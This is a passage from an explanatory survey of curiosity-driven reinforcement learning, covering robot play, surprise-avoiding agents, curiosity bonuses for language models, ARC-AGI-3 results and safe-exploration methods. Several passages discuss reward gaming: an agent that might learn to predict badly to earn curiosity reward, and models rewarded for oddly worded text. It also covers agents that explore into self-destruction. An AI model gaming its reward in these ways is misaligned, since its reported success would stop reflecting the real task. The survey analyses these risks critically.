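*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that moved around a 10-by-10-metre room containing one or two objects. It could turn, drive, and push or twist any object that was in view and within 2 metres. The agent had an inverse model like ICM's and a second network, the self-model, that predicted how large the inverse model's error would be for each possible action. It favoured actions with a high predicted error.

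The inverse model's error fell at first, as the model learned to recognise the agent's own movements. It rose again when the agent started to approach objects, because a push on an object is harder to infer from images than a turn of the camera. With two objects in the room, the agent reached a third stage, in which it brought them close together. This happened only when the self-model predicted errors far enough ahead (40 steps, for example, but not 5).

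The table compares agents trained with one object. The second row shows the agent just described. The agent in the last row had an inverse model whose image encoder kept its random starting weights.

| Agent | Time with an object in reach | Accuracy on pushes | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.4% | 42% | 12% |
| Curious | 61% | 51% | 29% |
| Curious, frozen encoder | 48% | 33% | 22% |

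The curious agent's attention to objects is well measured, and what it learned also helped it recognise objects. "Play" describes its behaviour more loosely, because Haber and colleagues counted a frame as play if an object was in view and within reach, even if the agent didn't move it.

A noise trap may also explain some of this attention. An object pressed into the floor stays still however hard the agent presses, so the inverse model can't work out the force. Haber and colleagues describe this problem and say it was unclear whether their other version, which predicted future features instead of actions, fully solved it. That version had an object in reach only 13% of the time.

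### Robot arms with things to handle

Groth and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. Its reward was again prediction error. In the run they describe, the arm did the following over 100,000 episodes:

- It pushed both cubes around, then pushed them up the slopes, which made them easier to pick up.
- After about 15,000 episodes it preferred the red cube and began to hold it in the air. By 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the slopes.
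- From about 40,000 it carried cubes over long distances and out of the workspace.
- At around 70,000 it balanced cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once.

Lifting probably became attractive because the model then had to predict height as well. Groth and colleagues measured reaching and lifting by testing a saved copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They based the rest of the timeline on watching the arm, including their remark that it investigated the cubes' stability "in a targeted way".

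The arm also lost skills it had learned, because a policy that has mastered lifting gets less reward for it and drifts towards other behaviour. Groth and colleagues therefore kept old copies of the policy to use as skills in later tasks. In one experiment, this worked about as well as a hand-designed sequence of practice tasks.

A robot arm driven only by curiosity may never touch anything if its world model is poor. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, gave a simulated arm several blocks and rewarded it for disagreement among an ensemble of world models. In their method, CEE-US, the models treat each object as a separate unit and apply the same learned rules to every pair of objects. A planner then looks for the actions that will lead to the most disagreement.

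After about 11 minutes of simulated experience, the arm was repeatedly moving a block, and after about 40 it was lifting blocks. After a little over an hour, it often threw and flipped them. The same planner took much longer to reach similar behaviour when it used ordinary networks instead of object-based ones. Agents that learned a policy from RND, ICM or one-step disagreement rarely touched the blocks even after more than six hours.

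Heat maps from a simpler 2-D environment help explain the difference. The object-based models soon disagreed mainly around the objects, while the ordinary networks took at least four times as long to give useful estimates and also disagreed strongly at the walls. CEE-US could later stack and throw blocks without further training. But it received the objects' positions instead of images, and Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the table with a large flat surface so that blocks couldn't fall off.

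*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) split the agent's curiosity into separate disagreement terms for vision and touch. Without the touch term, a simulated gripper rarely engaged with the object, because it could find plenty of disagreement while moving through empty space. With the touch term, it learned to grasp, because the sensors register forces only on contact.

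With four objects in the scene, a gripper rewarded only for disagreement about touch concentrated on roughly one of them. Adding disagreement about vision raised the effective number to about two. (This number is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the grasps in bits, so an even split between two objects gives exactly 2.)

The evidence from real robots is more limited. When Pathak and colleagues measured how often their robot arm touched objects, they counted any visible change in the scene as contact. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a stricter test, in which an arm above a desk had to explore the smaller of two drawers. With disagreement as its reward, the arm mostly ignored the drawer. It interacted with the drawer about ten times as often when people supplied 50 images showing what they wanted it to explore. Curiosity can lead a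 robot to interact with objects, but not necessarily the ones people want it to explore.

Some newer systems combine curiosity with explicit goals. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots with more curiosity were faster at learning to carry out instructions. Partway through training, they often did something that looked like play instead of what they were instructed to do. Robots without curiosity eventually generalised about as well but took much longer.

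The robot in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) proposes its own practice tasks and scores them for novelty. Over 50 rounds, its proposals covered seven kinds of interaction and more than 30 kinds of object. One proposal was to slide a black shoe towards itself, which scored highly because the robot hadn't yet combined that skill with that object. It succeeded on the second attempt and saved the new skill as code, so it kept the skill when it moved on, unlike Groth and colleagues' arm.

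### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the reward. Their agent earns more for states that resemble those it has already seen in the current episode:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \ln p(s_t)$$

where $p$ is a density model fitted to the episode so far. If the agent has spent nine of its ten steps in a shelter and one outside, another step in the shelter earns ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, while a step outside earns ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30.

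An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can do well in a quiet room by standing still. But in Tetris, new blocks keep falling, and the board fills up unless the player clears rows. SMiRL, an agent of this kind, learned to play almost perfectly without using the score, because clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same. Agents trained with the curiosity rewards ICM or RND built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

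The SMiRL agent also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom. As a simulated humanoid, it learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. The novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, which let them fall in more varied ways. Either no return to a dull starting point deterred them from harm, or the novelty of falling outweighed it.

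To predict whether rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise or for seeking novelty suits an environment better, Berseth and colleagues measured the variety (entropy) of states under each reward. They subtracted the entropy under random actions from each measurement and added the two differences. A negative sum means that avoiding surprise changes this variety more than seeking novelty does.

| Environment | Change with RND | Change with SMiRL | Sum |
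|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces nearly as much variety as RND does, so an agent can satisfy its curiosity without learning any skill, whereas keeping the board orderly takes skill. In Berzerk, seeking novelty makes much more difference than avoiding surprise. Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is more like Tetris because it keeps changing on its own, but they chose their test environments for this property and expected SMiRL, their surprise-avoiding method, to do badly in most Atari games.

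The two rewards can also work together, because SMiRL measures surprise within each episode, while most novelty bonuses track what the agent has seen over its whole lifetime. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape only by searching for doors to a safe room. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With a count-based bonus added, the agent experienced more surprise early in the episode and much less later.

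*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a bandit algorithm to choose whether to reward an agent for seeking or avoiding surprise. The algorithm favours whichever reward makes the entropy of the agent's experience differ more from that of a random agent. This should lead the agent to create order in Tetris and to explore in a still maze. But an agent could change entropy a lot without learning a useful skill, for example by constantly changing channels on a television in a quiet room.

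## Does curiosity help agents built on language models?

Most of the agents described so far started with untrained networks, so they predicted nearly everything badly at first. A language model has already been trained to predict text in a huge collection of human writing. An agent built on one can predict that keys open doors before it has tried a key, so it gains less from a reward for discovering this. Its remaining prediction errors mostly concern details of its situation, such as which key opens which door in a particular game.

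Researchers can also measure surprise in new ways, by comparing the agent's written prediction with the image it then sees, or by using the probability the model gave to its own answer.

Language models still need an incentive to explore, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers they try, a problem researchers call entropy collapse. Suppose a model uses algebra in 70% of its attempts at geometry problems and a diagram in the other 30%, and both usually work. Rewarding only correct answers may push algebra to 99%, and the model would then rarely draw a diagram for the problems that need one.

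### Comparing a written prediction with the next image

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WHAT YOU THINK IS WHAT YOU SEE*, apply prediction error to a vision-language agent with 3 billion parameters. Their method, GLANCE, works as follows:

1. The agent looks at an image and writes a description, some reasoning, a prediction of what will happen next, and an action. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it might predict that the box will end up on the target.
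2. A small network, the projector, turns the agent's internal state at the end of the written prediction into a predicted encoding of the next image.
3. After the action, a slow copy of the agent's image encoder (as in BYOL-Explore) encodes the image that really came next.
4. The agent's curiosity reward is the squared distance between the two encodings, multiplied by a small weight.

The researchers added this reward to three existing training methods and tested the agents on two grid puzzles, indoor navigation, a simulated robot arm and a drawing task. The averages cover all five tasks.

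| Training method | Average without curiosity | Average with curiosity | Sokoban without | Sokoban with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus grades for reasoning | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Task reward, credit assigned word by word | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Task reward, equal credit within each turn | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The paper gives an average of 0.55, but the five task scores average 0.58. Nearly three quarters of the gain in the last row comes from the robot arm, whose success rate rose from 0.25 to 0.66. The scores for individual arm skills are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests very few test runs.

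In the first method, another language model grades the agent's descriptions and predictions. Without those grades, success in Sokoban fell from 0.79 to 0.63, and curiosity raised it only to 0.67. Li and colleagues describe curiosity as a proxy for this supervision, but in Sokoban it recovered only a quarter of that drop.

The reward also tended to vanish early because the projector learned much faster than the image encoder. Li and colleagues therefore reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stopped changing. The error then jumped, and the success rate tended to rise afterwards. Resetting keeps the reward from vanishing, but much of the new error comes from erasing what the projector had learned rather than from anything new in the world.

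I see a more basic problem with the design: reinforcement learning could teach the agent to predict badly, because the agent writes the prediction itself and is rewarded when it fails. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the controller raises the error and a separate world model lowers it. The task reward and the grades work against this incentive to predict badly. Li and colleagues argue that curiosity encourages good reasoning, but they report task success, not the accuracy of the written predictions.

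The experiments also don't show that putting predictions into words matters. They include no version that predicts the next image without a written prediction, and no comparison with RND or ICM on the same agent. The tests were also small. A Sokoban episode allowed three turns of up to three moves each. In FrozenLake, the other grid puzzle, the experimenters switched off the random slipping. Leaving it on might have shown whether noise traps the agent. Li and colleagues say that their agents can learn to explore without task reward, but they report no experiment on this.

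### Bonuses for unusual reasoning

When a model trains on maths problems, it writes out its reasoning and a program checks the final answer, so there is no next image to predict. *CDE* adds curiosity to this kind of training in two ways.

The first bonus measures how unlikely the model found its own answer. For an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question $q$, it is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

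where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to each token. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for correctness, $\omega$ and $\alpha$ are weights, and $\kappa$ sets a cap on the bonus. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\omega = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. A correct answer with $B = 0.1$ then earns 1.1, and a less expected one with $B = 0.4$ earns 1.4. Wrong answers with the same values earn −0.9 and −0.6, so the model loses most when it is confidently wrong. The cap limits the bonus to 0.5, which means that no amount of strangeness can make a wrong answer profitable.

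The second bonus measures disagreement among several value heads on one shared network. Each head trains on its own random part of the data and predicts whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be correct, and the bonus is the standard deviation of these predictions. In worlds that are linear in known features, this bonus can estimate the same quantity as a count-based one. But it measures uncertainty about success rather than about what will happen next, so, like the first bonus, it doesn't involve a world model in the usual sense.

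The tests used four sets of maths problems and one model with 4 billion parameters. GRPO, the first learning method in the table, compares several answers to the same question, while PPO uses a value network.

| Learning method and bonus | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 48.2 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus that never shrinks | 48.2 |
| GRPO, perplexity bonus that shrinks steadily | 48.7 |
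| GRPO, perplexity bonus kept high, then cut abruptly | 50.6 |
| PPO, no bonus | 46.5 |
| PPO, disagreement among 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO, disagreement among 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO, disagreement among 16 heads | 48.6 |

The best versions gained about two points, and the perplexity bonus gave no gain unless it shrank. Some of the paper's larger gains rest on very few problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of 2024 AIME problems solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, which is about two more of the 30 problems.

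The perplexity bonus had a clearer effect on confidence. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. With the bonus, it stayed more confident in the correct ones.

Another option is to reward answers whose internal representation is new. *CDE* did a preliminary test of this using the SimHash counts mentioned in the section on counting, but it failed because most answers fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones. RND and the coin-flip counter also depend on the representation when applied to language models. If two different proofs have nearly the same encoding, the second gets about the same bonus as a repeat of the first would.

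### When odd wording looks like a new idea

A bonus for improbable text can reward strange phrasing instead of new reasoning. For example, a model might give nine tokens of a familiar ten-token solution a probability of 0.9 each, and the tenth, a bizarre synonym, a probability of 0.0001. The average surprise is about 1.02 per token. A different line of reasoning in which every token has a probability of 0.5 averages only 0.69, so it earns a smaller bonus.

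This resembles the television with a remote control, except that the agent produces the noise itself. Repeating an odd word makes it more probable, so its bonus shrinks, but the agent can always find another odd word.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) addresses part of the problem. Its curiosity reward also favours improbable reasoning steps, but includes a penalty meant to stop a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating it. The penalty would help with a single bizarre synonym, but less with a text that is mildly odd throughout.

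*CDE* caps the bonus and shrinks it to limit the risk of rewarding high-perplexity, low-quality answers, but doesn't measure how often such answers occur. The cap keeps the bonus from outweighing correctness, but among correct answers, oddly worded ones still get a larger reward. Computing the bonus from a representation that ignored wording would remove this incentive, but the SimHash test shows that a crude representation can also ignore differences in reasoning.

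### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent can track which goals it is getting better at instead of judging the novelty of text. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 248-million-parameter language model in Little-Zoo, a small world described entirely in text. The agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible without water for the plants.

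The main experiment had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and 0.1% (about 25) involved carnivores. An agent that picked goals at random for all 500,000 episodes would spend about 400,000 on impossible goals and 500 on carnivores. It would try each goal about 20 times, which is too few to measure progress on each goal separately.

MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. It measures learning progress as the absolute difference between the current prediction and that of an older version. If the predicted chance of growing a rabbit has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the goal scores 0.3. Mastered and impossible goals score about 0. The agent picks goals in proportion to these scores, with some random choices. Because similar goals have similar representations, practising with one animal also updates the predictions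 for others.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, tracking progress on each goal separately, and tracking progress on groups of goals that an expert had defined. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach 90% success in every category. The agent with those groups learned faster because the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could quickly ignore.

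MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by an average of 0.11 on goals the agent had never practised, compared with 0.53 when each goal was tracked separately and 0.09 when experts grouped the goals. Its error rose to 0.30 on goals involving carnivores. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world. Little-Zoo is deterministic and shows the agent everything in the scene, so it leaves out most of what makes exploration hard.

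### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that tests more capable models on abilities including exploration, modelling and goal-setting. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but must work out the rules and the goal itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. An agent that tried everything for the sake of novelty would therefore score badly even if it eventually won.

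The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning and summarised old context when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

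Newer models do far better, but how well they do still depends on memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, while the provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
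|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

World models did contribute to these results, but mostly as rules that the agents worked out during play. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Zeng and colleagues made the rules explicit with a harness in which a model writes them as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. The harness scored about 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. ARC Prize hasn't verified that score, and the researchers used a second model to rerun games that scored below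 80, then kept the better result.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses with short batches of actions. The agent records confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts in files, and has "no learned exploration policy". It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. However, one submission switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning.

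An agent that tests theories explores differently from one that seeks prediction error. If it has two theories about a blue square, it can pick an action for which they predict different results. This resembles planning for information gain, but the agent does it by reasoning in text and code, and it doesn't need a reward for each discovery.

Discovering the rules can still be the hardest part. In one game from *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games with hidden rules, Gemini beat seven of eight levels when it was told the rules and two when it wasn't. But Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five text games the researchers modelled on ARC-AGI-3, so some of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty probably lay in reading the grids.

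None of these accounts of ARC-AGI-3 attributes the scores to a novelty reward, and none includes a statement from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that it trains its main models with curiosity rewards. Any of them might still do so, since a model's behaviour in a game doesn't show which rewards were used to train it.

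## What harm can exploration do, and can it be limited?

An agent that dies in Montezuma's Revenge loses a few minutes of play, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase can break itself or injure someone. Routine actions are safer because the agent has evidence of what will happen. An exploring agent chooses an action partly because it lacks that evidence, which also makes the dangers hard to foresee.

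In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call this the problem of safe exploration. To learn about its environment, every agent sometimes has to take actions that look worse than the alternatives, and some of those actions may destroy it or trap it in a state it can't leave. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a robot helicopter that flies into the ground. They note that ε-greedy exploration and R-MAX do nothing to avoid such outcomes, and that coherent exploration over many steps may be more dangerous than random action. In the first section's treasure grid, for example, a directed explorer is far more likely than a random one to reach a chest that holds a bomb.

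Engineers can program some protections by hand, such as making a helicopter climb automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. But an agent often needs only a little prior knowledge to explore more safely. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know only a little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

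### When novelty outweighs risk

Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor it knows well or cross an icy yard. A delivery earns 2 either way. Each crossing of the yard carries a 1% chance of a fall that costs 100, so the expected cost is 1. The $n$th crossing also earns a novelty bonus of $5/\sqrt{n}$, with weight $\beta$. A robot that compares the routes one delivery at a time will cross the yard as long as

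$$\frac{5\beta}{\sqrt{n}} > 1$$

The table also shows what happens if the robot must refuse any route with an estimated risk above 0.5%, and if it wrongly estimates the risk at 0.1%. Its estimate stays fixed.

| Weight β | Estimated risk per crossing | Hard limit | Crossings it would make | True chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | none | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | none | 6 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 1% | none | 24 | 21% |
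| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 624 | 99.8% |

Lowering the weight reduces the risk, but the right weight depends on the penalty for a fall. If the penalty were 1,000, the robot would stay out of the yard at any weight up to 2. The hard limit works at every weight if the robot's estimate is right, but the novelty bonus is largest where the robot has the least data to estimate from.

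*ExploreVLA* (2026) uses a softer rule for self-driving cars. A planned route earns a novelty bonus only if its safety score exceeds a threshold, so the agent gets no bonus for a novel collision. In the example, removing the bonus would make the yard worth 1 and the corridor worth 2.

### The agent that must try everything

Theories of learning usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if this is true. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens when some mistakes may be permanent.

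Their agent has a single life with no resets. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1,

$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi$ is the future reward the agent can expect from there, and $V^*$ is the most that any policy could expect. Both are discounted and scaled so that the maximum is 1. This is a weak requirement in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit.

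The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption about the real environment, meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before it could no longer do anything fatal.

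The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to press a certain button, but presses it only seven times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the eighth press and then gives the maximum reward forever. A computer could calculate its probabilities too, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never presses the button an eighth time, so it has the same experience in both environments. In the second, it could have had perfect rewards at any time by pressing the button again. It therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
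4. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same argument applies to any computable course of action of a fixed length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these courses of action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

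A weaker guarantee, in which only the average gap has to shrink to zero, leads to nearly the same result.

The theorem doesn't specify how long any of this takes. More importantly, a useful agent doesn't need a guarantee that covers every computable environment, including those where the eighth press of a button leads to paradise. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he sensibly never tested the idea.

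Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that weighs probabilities can make the same choice to stop exploring. In their example, one action always pays 0.5. The other either pays 1 from some unknown step on or never pays, and the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. Early tests are worthwhile, but if a test at step 100 still pays nothing, the chance that the action will ever pay is only 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another test would reduce the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at most 0.455, so it does better to stop.

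Most curiosity-driven agents have no such guarantee of optimality. RND, for instance, can leave half a maze unexplored. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that these agents will destroy themselves, but they still can. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent kept sliding into lava.

### Exploring only where the model expects safety

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, reward an agent for going where its world model is uncertain, as OPAX does, but restrict which policies it may use. Each harmful event, such as a collision, has a cost, and the expected total per episode must not exceed a budget $d$. The agent keeps a set of world models that fit its data and looks for the policy with the most uncertainty along its route, subject to

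$$\max_{f} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $f$ is correct. Suppose the budget is 5 and three plausible models predict costs of 2, 4 and 9 for a policy. The agent has to reject it because of the 9. If it then gathers data with safer policies and the predictions change to 2, 3 and 4, it may use the policy after all. Safe exploration thus gradually increases what the agent is allowed to do.

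The ActSafe paper (As et al.) proves that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, that the designers know the safety costs and how abruptly the dynamics can change, and that the true dynamics lie within the model's range of plausible predictions. In tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring, while OPAX and a version of ActSafe that relied on the model's average prediction both did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

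When the agent used camera images, it first needed 200,000 steps of practice without any safety requirement, because an untrained neural network can't identify what is dangerous. After that, it violated the constraints much less than earlier methods, but it still violated them once in a task with sparse rewards. On a real robot, someone would have to make that initial practice safe by other means.

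A successor, SOOPER, described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a cautious policy and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if it took that action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 6, a forecast of 3 lets the agent continue, while a forecast of 5 makes it switch. The agent can try risky behaviour inside its world model, but an imagined rollout ends as soon as it would trigger the fallback. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get, so it learns better behaviour that doesn't trigger the fallback.

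The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach its goal. Over five training runs, the car finished with about twice the reward of its initial cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is good evidence that an agent can learn safely on real hardware, although the task was small and the car started with a policy from a simulator.

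The budget in both methods limits the average cost per episode, not the chance of a particular disaster. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 5, the agent may average five collisions per episode. Both methods also reset the agent between episodes. According to Wendl and colleagues, limiting the probability of entering particular states and learning without resets are open problems.

### Rejecting dangerous plans in imagination

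An agent can also use a world model to check its plans before acting. The agent in *SafeDreamer* (2023) simulates many action sequences and chooses among those whose predicted safety violations fall below a threshold. This fails if the model wrongly predicts that something dangerous is harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trained a model on images of a car that never entered a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated driving into that area, the simulated car jumped to a safe place outside it.

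To limit harm, UNISafe trains an ensemble and treats strong disagreement among its predictions as a failure to avoid, whereas Plan2Explore rewards disagreement. UNISafe overrides a proposed action if it seems likely to lead to a known failure or to high uncertainty. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

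| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. It also needed 3,000 recorded attempts in advance, including failures. Because it keeps the robot away from unfamiliar situations, it also prevents the robot from gathering the experience that would improve the world model. Seo and colleagues suggest collecting such data with uncertainty as an intrinsic reward, but that again requires a safe way to explore.

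Disagreement between models is also an unreliable warning, because all the models can make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car in a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The models kept agreeing until the car crashed. The paper's filter instead compares each prediction with what the car then observes. As the prediction error grows, the filter allows for a wider range of possible states and bases its safety estimate on the worst of them, so it steered the car away in time.

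On a real robot arm with a dustpan, this filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best alternative when the camera images arrived late. But it reacts only after the model has started to make errors, so it can't prevent an accident that happens at the first error.

The world model's features limit what all these filters can distinguish. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same encoding, so the filter has to treat them alike. Among the designs tested, one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. However, this design requires people to label the relevant dangers beforehand.

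### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without outside knowledge, which a mentor can provide.

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it defers eventually falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

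In an experiment, Mentee acted in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. But a mentor that knows every trap is unusually good, and Mentee can still end up in a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

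Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it has seen before. They prove that the average amount by which its reward falls short of the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent needs no prior knowledge of its environment, but it does need a measure of similarity to judge when what it learned in one situation applies to another.

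The guarantee also weakens when situations differ in many ways. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall after a million steps is about 0.03 if situations vary along one dimension and 0.53 if they vary along ten. Amodei and colleagues also warn that an agent may explore too often, or too fast, for a person to check its actions.

### Practising in simulation

An agent can make its worst mistakes in a simulator, where they do no damage. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that policies trained only in simulation met their safety constraints on two real robots. Simulation can also supply the cautious policy that a method like SOOPER needs before it starts learning on real hardware.

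The designers need a simulator that includes the relevant dangers, and some idea of how far the simulator differs from reality. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator can't perfectly capture many complex situations. If the delivery robot had practised in a simulated yard without ice, it might start real deliveries with an estimated risk of 0.1%, and the hard limit would let it cross.

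## Would a capable agent that valued novelty be safe for people?

The agents in the previous section do harm by accident, some by slipping on ice and others, like Cohen and colleagues' agent, because they have to try everything. A much more capable agent might foresee the harm and act anyway to learn something. How likely that is depends partly on how such an agent would become curious.

### Being trained on curiosity and having it as a goal

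In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes three things people call curiosity: something they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably need the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will value finding things out.

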